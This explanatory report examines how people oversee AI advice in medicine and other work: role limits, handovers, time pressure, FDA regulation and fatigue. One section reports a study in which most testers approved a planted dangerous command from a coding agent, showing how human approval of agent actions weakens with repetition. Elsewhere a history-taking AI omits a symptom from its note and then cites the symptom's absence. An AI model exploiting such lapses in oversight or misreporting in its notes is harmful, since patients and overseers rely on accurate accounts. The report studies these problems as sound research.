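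A narrow role also makes it clearer what a hospital has to validate. If an AI only recommends whether to recall a woman, the hospital can compare its recommendations with later diagnoses and notice when they change. In Aberdeen, the AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues think this could be natural variation or the result of a software update on the mammography machines. A similar change would be much harder to notice in a chatbot that answers any question a doctor asks.

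### An AI that takes histories but cannot give advice

A mammography tool can only produce scores and marks, but a language model talking to a patient can easily go beyond its assigned role. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a way to prevent this. Their Google DeepMind system interviews patients by text and drafts a note for a physician. It is not allowed to give patients individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient.

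One part of the system asks the questions, and another checks each reply for advice and rewrites it if necessary before the patient sees it. After the interview, the system writes a note containing the patient's account, any measurements, possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the physician approves it.

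The researchers tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor went through the same case with the AI, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians were under the same ban on advice as the AI and had to write the same kind of note. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and other physicians rated the results.

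| | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews in which raters found no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The comparison probably makes the clinicians look worse than they are, because they had no training in this way of working and physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses with patients as they go. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how clinicians perform in practice. The better test of the arrangement is whether the physician's review made the AI's work safer, and those results were mixed.

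Reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13, while edits to the early-career physicians' diagnoses improved them in 12 cases. This fits the earlier calculation that a reviewer who helps a weaker system can harm a stronger one. Part of the difference may be statistical, since good diagnoses have more room to get worse. The reviewers corrected details that the AI had made up and improved its follow-up plans, but raters judged that they had failed to edit the AI's message to the patient appropriately in 43% of cases.

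Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing an AI interview than conducting a full consultation by text. But the consultation times come from an earlier study, and neither figure includes any follow-up a reviewer requested. Reviewing the AI's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because the AI's were longer.

The study did not test the same AI without the ban on advice, so it can't show whether the ban improved care. The ban is valuable mainly because it keeps the decision with the physician. If the AI flags possible cancer, for example, a physician can consider whether that is plausible before the patient hears about it.

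A later version had a broader role with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it interview 100 people before urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. This time it told patients about possible diagnoses, presented as things to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The AI's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and had it at the top in 56%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether telling patients about diagnoses made their care better or worse.

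### What can go wrong at a handover?

Dividing work between people and AI creates handovers, and some of the failures in these studies happened during them. In Aberdeen, the mammograms of 29% of women never reached the AI because an old IT system ended its session after 30 minutes without activity. Two radiologists still read those mammograms, so the women lost only the extra check. If the AI had been one of the two readers, the hospital would have needed to notice the missing results and find another radiologist.

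The person who needs the AI's output may also not read it in time. In 16 of 60 surveys at the Boston clinic, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read the AI's transcript or summary before the appointment. If a clinic shortens appointments because it expects the AI to have collected the history, patients whose clinicians have not read it may get less attention than they would have without AI.

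Handovers can take up some of the time that AI saves. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* describes an NHS study that replaced one of two mammogram readers with AI. Another expert had to settle disagreements more often than when both readers were human, so a hospital that counts only the first readings would overestimate the time saved.

Notes can lose information too. In one of the simulated cases, the history-taking AI left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note, then cited the absence of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A physician who read only the note would have found the argument reasonable. The transcript was on the same screen, but checking every note against it would use up much of the time the AI saved.

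Even the transcript covers only what the AI asked about. The AI covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, more than either group of clinicians, and doctors aren't expected to ask about every item. But a physician reviewing a chest-pain interview may not notice that the AI never asked whether the pain spreads to the arm. Editing the note can't supply the answer, which a doctor taking the history in person could get by asking. In interviews afterwards, some reviewers said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient directly.

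## How does time pressure change reliance on AI?

Time pressure probably makes professionals rely somewhat more on AI advice that they can read at a glance. In the most relevant experiment, pathologists moved their estimates further towards an AI's with a ten-second deadline than with no deadline. But that experiment was small, and older experiments with other kinds of automation found both increases and decreases in reliance.

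### Why haste could raise or lower reliance

Time pressure will probably make a doctor rely more on an AI's diagnosis if checking it against the patient's record is the slow part, and less if reading it is. She can read "strained muscle" in a second, and if she has no time to go through the blood tests, she is likely to accept it. A page of reasoning about each patient takes a minute or more to read, so when the waiting room is full she may decide without opening it.

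Rice, Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure*, found that people depended more on automation when they were short of time, which supports the first prediction. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, also varied how reliable the automation was. Their participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

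The formula from the first section gives the same pattern. Suppose haste lowers the invented professional's own accuracy from 70% to 60%. If the professional still accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, joint accuracy is 71% with an AI that is right in 60% of cases and 96.6% with one that is right in 98%. If haste also raises those acceptance rates to 98% and 80%, joint accuracy falls to 64% with the first AI but rises to 97.5% with the second. The extra reliance makes no difference when the AI is right in about 94% of cases. Relying more on a very accurate AI can therefore be a sensible response to having too little time.

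Researchers often cite *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020; in print 2022) for the second prediction. In two laboratory experiments, participants screened X-rays of luggage with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and time pressure lowered performance with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure lowered performance only among people working alone.

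Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a case of reduced reliance under time pressure, but the main results concern accuracy. People in a hurry mostly did worse than the highly reliable aid, so they clearly didn't simply follow it. That doesn't show that they relied on it less than people with more time did, and according to Salatino and colleagues, participants agreed with many of its wrong recommendations.

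The two lines of research also used different tasks. In the drone experiment, people with more time could use the extra time to evaluate the aid's recommendation. In the luggage experiment, people had a few seconds to search a cluttered image, and advice that came first took up some of their attention. But the difference in tasks does not fully explain the different results. In a later experiment by Rieger and Manzey, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people also had to search, this time for target letters in a simulated medical task. Under time pressure, they searched less and followed the aid without checking it thoroughly, which is consistent with the first prediction.

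### Measuring the pull of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves a person. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees an AI's estimate of 40% and revises their own to 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

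The measure becomes awkward when people overshoot the advice or move away from it, because the result then falls outside the range from 0 to 1. If the AI's estimate equals the person's first one, the formula divides by zero. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a normalised version:

reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, regardless of its direction. Here is how the two measures compare when the initial estimate is 20% and the advice is 40%.

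| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 45% | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The normalised version is always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. A pathologist who moves from 20% to 15%, away from the advice, still gets a reliance score of 0.17.

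Scores around 0.5 are not alarming in themselves, because moving about halfway towards advice is generally reasonable if the advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate. People typically move only about 30% of the way. In a study of cancer risk that Rosbach and colleagues cite, family doctors moved 54% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate.

### The experiment with pathologists

Laboratories need to know the share of tumour cells in a sample because a genetic test can miss a mutation if that share is too low. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires about 25%. If a sample contains 15% and the pathologist estimates 30%, the laboratory may run the test, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the tumour lacks the mutation. Doctors use these results to choose treatments. Pathologists normally estimate the share by eye because counting cells takes too long, and their estimates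 often disagree.

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained experts estimate this share in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. In each round, ten images had a ten-second countdown and the other ten had no time limit. Each expert was randomly assigned a time condition and a set of images to start with.

The AI was a real program that detects and classifies cells. It did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because it was trained on only one of the three image collections in the study. Experts saw its estimate, the cells it had detected, and example images meant to explain its reasoning.

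The table gives the average distance between the experts' estimates and the correct figure, in percentage points.

| | No deadline | Ten-second deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Expert with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The deadline added 1.7 points to the error when experts worked alone and 0.5 points when they had the AI. Hurried experts with the AI were slightly more accurate than unhurried experts without it. The AI seems to have offset most of the harm done by haste, but the evidence is weak. The harm to experts working alone is significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.045, or about 0.09 two-sided), and the difference between 1.7 and 0.5 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.46). The evidence that the AI improved accuracy across all images is much stronger, although the AI round always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

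Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without a deadline to 0.54 with one (*p* = 0.017). A separate statistical model estimated how much weight the experts gave to the AI and to their own first estimates in their final answers. Without a deadline, the weights were 0.41 for the AI and 0.57 for the expert. With a deadline, they were 0.48 and 0.50, so the experts still gave their own judgment slightly more weight.

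The deadline changed reliance on the AI modestly, by about as much as one step of experience. Experts relied on the AI about 0.06 less for each step up a four-step scale of years in the field, from under five to over fifteen.

Time pressure does not seem to have made the experts less confident. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group that appears to use the same data, reports average confidence with the AI of 3.65 out of 5 without a deadline and 3.63 with one. Telling professionals to take more time when they feel unsure might therefore do little to counter the effects of haste.

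### Did haste lead to more errors, or larger ones?

To count negative consultations, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it and the true figure were on the same side of 25%, the requirement for DNA sequencing. They found 38 negative consultations in 560 assessments with AI, which is the 7% rate given in the first section. Nineteen occurred with a deadline and 19 without one.

Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent in this experiment. But with only 19 cases in each group, the true rates could differ by about 4 percentage points in either direction, which would be a large change for a rate of 7%.

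The resulting errors were larger under time pressure. The final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points in the 19 cases with a deadline and 19.4 points in the 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that haste makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test the difference statistically because there were so few cases. Judging by the published spread of the errors, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in five if haste had no effect. The finding is plausible, since people who move further towards wrong advice will end up further from the truth, but it needs testing in a larger experiment.

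The same count also shows a problem unrelated to deadlines. Experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% line in 67 cases, but the AI was right in only 29 of them. Although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, it moved experts across the line from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A laboratory that uses the estimate only to decide whether to run a test should care more about these switches than about the average improvement.

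The experiment also does not show whether time pressure makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. In the statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues did not report these weights separately for work done with and without time pressure. If time pressure raises only the weight given to the better estimates, it could do more good than harm.

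### Could unsteady estimates explain the result?

Part of the measured rise in reliance may come from less consistent estimates, because the experts' two estimates of each image were two weeks apart. Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and two weeks later the expert ignores the AI and judges the image afresh. The average reliance score is 0.17 if the new estimate is equally likely to be 4 points higher or lower than the first, and 0.31 if it is equally likely to be 8 points higher or lower. Time pressure probably makes estimates vary more, so it could raise the reliance score even of an expert who ignores the AI.

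The statistical model may also overstate how much time pressure increases reliance on AI. A hurried first estimate is a poorer guide to what the expert will think two weeks later, so the model may give more weight to the AI's estimate even if the AI had no more influence. Researchers could measure this effect by having a control group judge the same images twice without AI, half of them under time pressure. They could then calculate how far the second estimates happened to move towards the AI's and subtract that from the rise in reliance.

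### How closely did it resemble ordinary work?

The participants were well suited to the question. Twenty-five of the 28 were pathologists, two were pathologists in training, and one was a non-physician who worked with pathology samples. More than half had over 15 years of experience. But they were volunteers from one professional network, and three of the 31 who started did not return for the second round.

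The participants worked online, on isolated images, without the patient's history or other views of the tissue. They may have taken less care than they would with a real patient. The example images on the screen may also have made the AI seem more trustworthy, which would increase reliance on it with or without a deadline.

The countdown for each image was the least realistic part of the study, since pathologists rarely face one. They have a pile of cases to finish by the end of the day, so they can spend longer on a hard case and make up the time on others. The countdown prevented this. It also created brief pressure, which is different from the loss of attention that can build up over a long session.

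The form of the advice probably matters as much as the deadline. A pathologist can read "40%" almost instantly, so even a ten-second limit leaves time to use it, but a language model's three-paragraph analysis would take longer than that to read. The experiment therefore supports the first prediction for short advice but provides little evidence about long advice, which hurried professionals may skim or skip.

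### Newer experiments with deadlines

More recent experiments have mostly used simulated tasks and lay participants. In Tatasciore and Loft (2024), *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had to choose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With less time, they were less accurate in deciding when to accept the advice and found the work more demanding.

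The researchers also varied how much information the system gave about the basis for its advice. More information made people more accurate, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. Better explanations may therefore not protect hurried professionals, because people need time to use them.

The effect of time pressure may depend on when the AI's advice appears. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), a study with lay participants, the researchers expected time pressure to increase overreliance when people saw the AI's answer first, but not necessarily when they had to answer before seeing it, since answering first slows them down. The luggage experiments fit this reasoning, because the aid protected people from the effects of haste only when its advice came after their own inspection.

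However, answering first only helps if there is time to do it. In ten seconds, a professional may be able to form an impression of an image, but not of a patient's record.

In pilot tests for that study, many people reported either ignoring the AI or relying on it heavily. If professionals divide the same way, both predictions about haste could be true, each for different people. A small change in average reliance could then hide large changes in opposite directions, so a hospital would learn more from each clinician's record than from the average.

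### The FDA's rule on urgent decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already treats a lack of time as a reason to regulate software. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The agency explains how it applies them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. To escape regulation, the software must:

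1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor
2. work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgment
4. enable the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

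According to the FDA, urgency makes the fourth criterion harder to meet because a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user can't adequately consider other information.

The guidance includes pairs of similar programs that the FDA would treat differently. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against those on the left if they meet its other conditions.

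| Outside the FDA's focus | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |

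Software that uses reported heart-tracing changes and blood tests to identify a possible heart attack is also a device, both because it gives a specific diagnosis and because the decision is urgent. The junior doctor's chest-pain system would probably fall into this group.

A company that sells such software has to meet the requirements for medical devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. This makes sense, because if the doctor has no time to check an answer, somebody should test the system beforehand. But testing can establish only how often the system is wrong, and the doctor still can't tell which answers are wrong.

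### What changed from 2022?

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for urgent decisions failed the third criterion because the agency considered that it directs clinicians to act instead of supporting their judgment. In January 2026, the FDA dropped this argument from its explanation of the third criterion and moved its discussion of urgency and automation bias to the fourth. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) pointed out that one reference to urgency remained under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. The FDA deleted it in the correction three weeks later.

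The practical change is small. The 2022 guidance already included, under the fourth criterion, the sentence about clinicians not having enough time, so urgent software failed both the third and fourth criteria. It now fails mainly on the fourth, which is enough because software has to meet all four. Some of the FDA's examples still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

Lawyers disagree about the effect of dropping urgency from the third criterion. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that the change lets clinicians use software in more ways without the software counting as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed. The text of the fourth criterion supports Covington's conclusion.

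The move strengthens the legal argument. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that when the 2022 version came out, the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson objected that Congress had never mentioned time-critical decisions. But the law does require that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, which they can't do without time to read it.

The FDA's psychological argument, that automation bias increases in urgent situations, is weaker. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes the agency for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The pathology experiment provides some newer support, because reliance rose under time pressure, but negative consultations did not become more frequent. The FDA therefore states its claim more firmly than the evidence justifies, but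 its rule needs only the simpler point about time to review.

### Which decisions are time-critical?

The most practical complaint is that the FDA does not define "time-critical". Covington notes that the agency left the term undefined in 2022 and again in 2026. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and National Law Review warns that the term could cover many kinds of care. Developers can therefore struggle to predict whether a product must meet device requirements.

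A decision can be defined as time-critical if the professional has to make it before they can review the basis of the AI's recommendation. If a review takes five minutes, a decision due in 30 seconds is time-critical and one due in two hours is not.

Some of the FDA's examples are surprisingly broad by this definition. A doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack in the next 24 hours has to act soon, but often has five minutes to look at the reasons for the warning. The FDA also counts software that uses daily heart rate and oxygen readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go into hospital. Its examples seem to depend more on how urgent the illness is than on how much time a clinician has to check the output. One argument for this is that a mistake about an urgent illness is harder to correct later.

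The definition also covers situations that the FDA's examples leave out. Choosing a cholesterol drug is not urgent, and the FDA gives a program that lists suitable ones as an example of software that can escape regulation. But a doctor with ten minutes for the whole appointment may not have five to spare for reviewing the list. The FDA asks whether the software's intended users should have enough time, which a developer can state in advance. Whether they do have enough time depends on how many patients the clinic books, which the developer doesn't control.

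Covington also notes that the guidance does not directly address AI, including chatbots for clinicians. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market. Monitoring could help with crowded appointments if it recorded how much time clinicians had to review each recommendation and how much they used.

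## How do fatigue and long sessions change reliance on AI?

Tired professionals make more mistakes, but the few experiments that gave tired people wrong automated advice did not find that they followed it more often. Repetition may be a bigger problem. When testers had to approve an AI's commands one at a time, 86% approved a clearly dangerous one.

People use the word fatigue for several problems. Tiredness comes from long hours or lost sleep. Fading attention comes from watching for something that rarely happens, and it can affect a well-rested person within an hour. Habit comes from giving the same answer so often that people stop reading the question. The junior doctor with the chest-pain system could have all three. She has been awake for 20 hours, the system's last 40 answers were right, and she clicked "accept" each time. A night's sleep would cure her tiredness, but the next day she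 would still see a long run of correct answers and click "accept" for each one.

### Attention fades when errors are rare

Research on fading attention began with radar operators, who became worse at spotting enemy ships and aircraft the longer they watched the screen. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes this decline, known as the vigilance decrement. It also describes a related effect in which radiologists find a smaller share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rare, perhaps because they expect each image to be normal.

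People who review AI output are in a similar position, because a better AI gives them fewer errors to find. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people working manually. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in both experts and beginners when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

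Work can become safer even when the reviewer catches a smaller share of the AI's errors. Suppose a better AI makes 2 errors per 100 outputs instead of 10, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. Uncaught errors still fall, from 4 to 1.6 per 100 outputs. But an employer who still assumes a 60% catch rate may trust the AI with decisions that are too serious for it.

Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested how a long session affects accuracy and reliance. They had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of two tasks, an automated aid marked enemy tanks in a photograph, and the students had 20 seconds to confirm or change its recommendation on whether to strike. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in shape. The aid was right 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

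The students became less accurate over time, especially with the less reliable aid. They also followed the aid less, although the researchers had predicted that they would lean on it more to save effort. *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (2016), an earlier report on the same experiment, adds that reliance fell less when the aid was reliable. Long sessions can therefore lead to underreliance too, since a bored operator who starts overruling an aid that is right 87% of the time will often be wrong.

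Professionals may keep their attention better than students do. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe an English breast screening trial with data from more than a million women, in which pairs of readers examined mammograms in batches of about 35. In half of the pairs, both readers took the batch in the same order, so if their attention faded, it would have faded on the same mammograms. In the other half, one reader worked in reverse order. If attention faded, these pairs should have found more cancers, but both groups found about the same number (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.97 to 1.06). Readers also recalled fewer women for further tests as a batch went on.

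This is strong evidence against a large loss of attention within a batch, but a batch is short. Readers in the study by Taib and colleagues took 25 seconds per mammogram, and at that rate 35 mammograms would take about 15 minutes.

### Approving the same kind of request again and again

Psychologists call the habit of ignoring frequent false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, cite an experiment with simulated drones in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system that often raised false alarms.

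An AI agent that asks for permission before each step may have the same effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how people handle such requests from the company's programming agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the command shown in one routine request with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

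Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Although the drop is large, most testers missed the command even early on. If 17% of all testers had refused it, about 179 people would have done so instead of 143. By this estimate, the decline over longer sessions explains only about 36 of the 910 misses.

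It is also uncertain whether longer sessions caused the drop. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, or how many testers each figure is based on. Testers who approve everything without reading probably reach their 50th request sooner, so the later group may have included more careless people. A better study would randomly assign testers to see the dangerous command as their 5th, 25th or 100th request. Some could also watch the first 99 commands without approving them. If they caught the dangerous one more often than testers who had clicked "approve" 99 times, habit would be a better explanation than fading attention.

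The artificial setting could have biased the catch rate in either direction. The testers were not working on their own code and may have assumed that a destructive command could do little damage in a test environment, so developers with real customer data at stake might read more carefully. But people also tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to catch than a subtly harmful one.

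Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most human approvals by default, which lets its agent work longer without interruption. That change is easier to justify if human review looks unreliable. This is no reason to doubt the count of 143, but the rate depends on which commands the company chose and how it presented them, so an independent study with other commands would be valuable.

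In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. How often people avoid the requests is better evidence that they find them tiresome. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched to a mode that skips the requests or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips requests.

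People reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan describes a whole piece of work that a reader can compare with what they wanted. But people may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer another one, so the rejection rate does not measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

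### Tired radiologists without AI

Much of the evidence on tiredness in professional work comes from radiologists working without AI. Patel and colleagues studied 10,090 body CT scans read between 2014 and 2018 by 32 radiology fellows, who had finished their basic specialist training. They counted a reading as an error if a later correction affected the patient's care. *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* (Yee, 2020) reports the error rates for each half of the day and night shifts.

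| Time of reading | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 7 a.m. to noon | 1.1% |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | 2.6% |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | 2.5% |
| Midnight to 7 a.m. | 3.7% |

The rate rose during both shifts and was higher overall at night (3%) than by day (2%), so both hours worked and time of day may matter. Some of the difference between shifts could come from the patients, since people who need a scan at 3 a.m. may be sicker and harder to diagnose.

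Other studies of everyday practice mostly find an effect in the same direction, but its size varies widely. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe one study of 2.9 million examinations, in which major errors were more common on long shifts, on busy shifts and towards the end of a shift. In another, ten trainees read 8,062 images on shifts of more than ten hours, and their rate of major errors was 2% in the last two hours and 1% before that. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites much smaller differences. For X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT, the rate of major errors was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, it was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight.

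Good working conditions may prevent much of the harm from fatigue. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that supervisors corrected slightly fewer emergency reports at night than by day, a difference that could be due to chance. The hospital studied limits shifts to 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Its radiologists also had less to do at night, about 20 reports an hour compared with 26 by day.

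Laboratory tests avoid the problem of different patients by using selected images. The table shows four tests that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Readers | Score when rested | Score when tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding fractures, before and after a day's work | 40 | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Finding lung nodules, before and after a day's work | 22 trainees | 0.79 | 0.75 |
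| Finding major fractures, rested or after eight hours' work | 20 rested, 20 tired | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| Reading bone X-rays, on a normal day and after a night shift | 12 | 0.926 | 0.806 |

The nodule test also included 22 fully qualified radiologists, whose accuracy did not fall. An ordinary day's work therefore seems to do little harm to experienced readers. A night shift may do much more harm, but that result comes from only 12 people, seven of them trainees.

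Eye-tracking in the night-shift test showed that tired radiologists took 34% longer to first look at a fracture, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Overnight Shifts Negatively Affect Radiologists’ Performance*. This delay may not matter when an AI marks the fracture, but if the AI misses it, the radiologist has to find it without help, and a tired one may stop searching too soon.

### Do tired people follow wrong advice more often?

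Many researchers assume that fatigue and long sessions change how much people rely on AI. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a trial registration, lists cognitive fatigue during long shifts among the causes of automation bias, but the trial was designed to measure only the bias, not how fatigue changes it. No published trial appears to have given doctors or lawyers both right and wrong AI advice when they were rested and again when they were tired.

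The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Smith and colleagues with 36 military personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. The participants stayed awake for 24 hours and searched sonar images in four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked unaided in one of the first two sessions. In the other three, an automatic system circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle.

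| With automatic cues | Rested | About midnight | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Confidence in wrong detections (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Time taken | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |

By the last session, the participants rated their sleepiness at about 8 on a nine-point scale, up from 4. They did not accept more wrong cues than when they were rested, but the statistical evidence supports a change in this rate about as much as it supports no change.

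Tiredness seems to have affected participants' confidence more than their reliance on AI. They became more confident in their wrong detections but not in their right ones, so their confidence became a poorer guide to which detections were wrong. The navy uses these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a threat. Similarly, a tired doctor who is more confident in a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

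The tired sessions always came last, so practice may have offset some of the effects of tiredness. Trust may also have fallen because participants had seen more of the system's mistakes. Nobody worked without cues when tired, so the experiment can't show whether the cues protected tired participants. Smith and colleagues doubt that they did, because operators in their earlier study also kept up their performance through a night without cues.

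Clegg, Wickens and colleagues found in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* that people working with an automated aid checked more at a low point in their daily rhythm. They had 49 students run a simulated life-support system for astronauts at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The aid diagnosed several faults correctly and then got one wrong. Before that fault, the 5 a.m. group checked oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. The 5 a.m. group also took more steps to verify the wrong diagnosis than a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group verified both to the same extent.

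The extra checking did not lead to better repairs. On average, 17% of the students' attempted repairs were correct after the wrong diagnosis, compared with 89% after a correct one. The two groups did not differ significantly. The 5 a.m. group had not stayed up all night, but Clegg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people who had lost sleep also gathered more information. They think people who feel tired compensate by becoming more active.

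These results are evidence against the idea that tired people simply do what the machine recommends. But all come from simulations, and the participants had good reason to be suspicious. The sonar system raised false alarms in every session, and Clegg and colleagues had told the students to verify the aid's diagnoses. A doctor on a hundredth night shift, using an AI that is nearly always right, may not check its output as carefully.

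Tiredness can also lower accuracy without changing reliance, because a tired reviewer who rejects a wrong answer is less likely to find the right one. The invented professional from the first section works with an AI that is right in 90% of cases. If tiredness lowers the professional's own accuracy from 70% to 60% and nothing else changes, joint accuracy falls by about one percentage point. The loss is small because the professional redoes only about one case in ten.

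### Is supervising AI tiring in itself?

Supervising AI may cause fatigue as well as suffer from it. In January 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their cognitive capacity, which the researchers call "brain fry". The researchers asked whether this had ever happened, so the 14% may include people who had experienced it only once.

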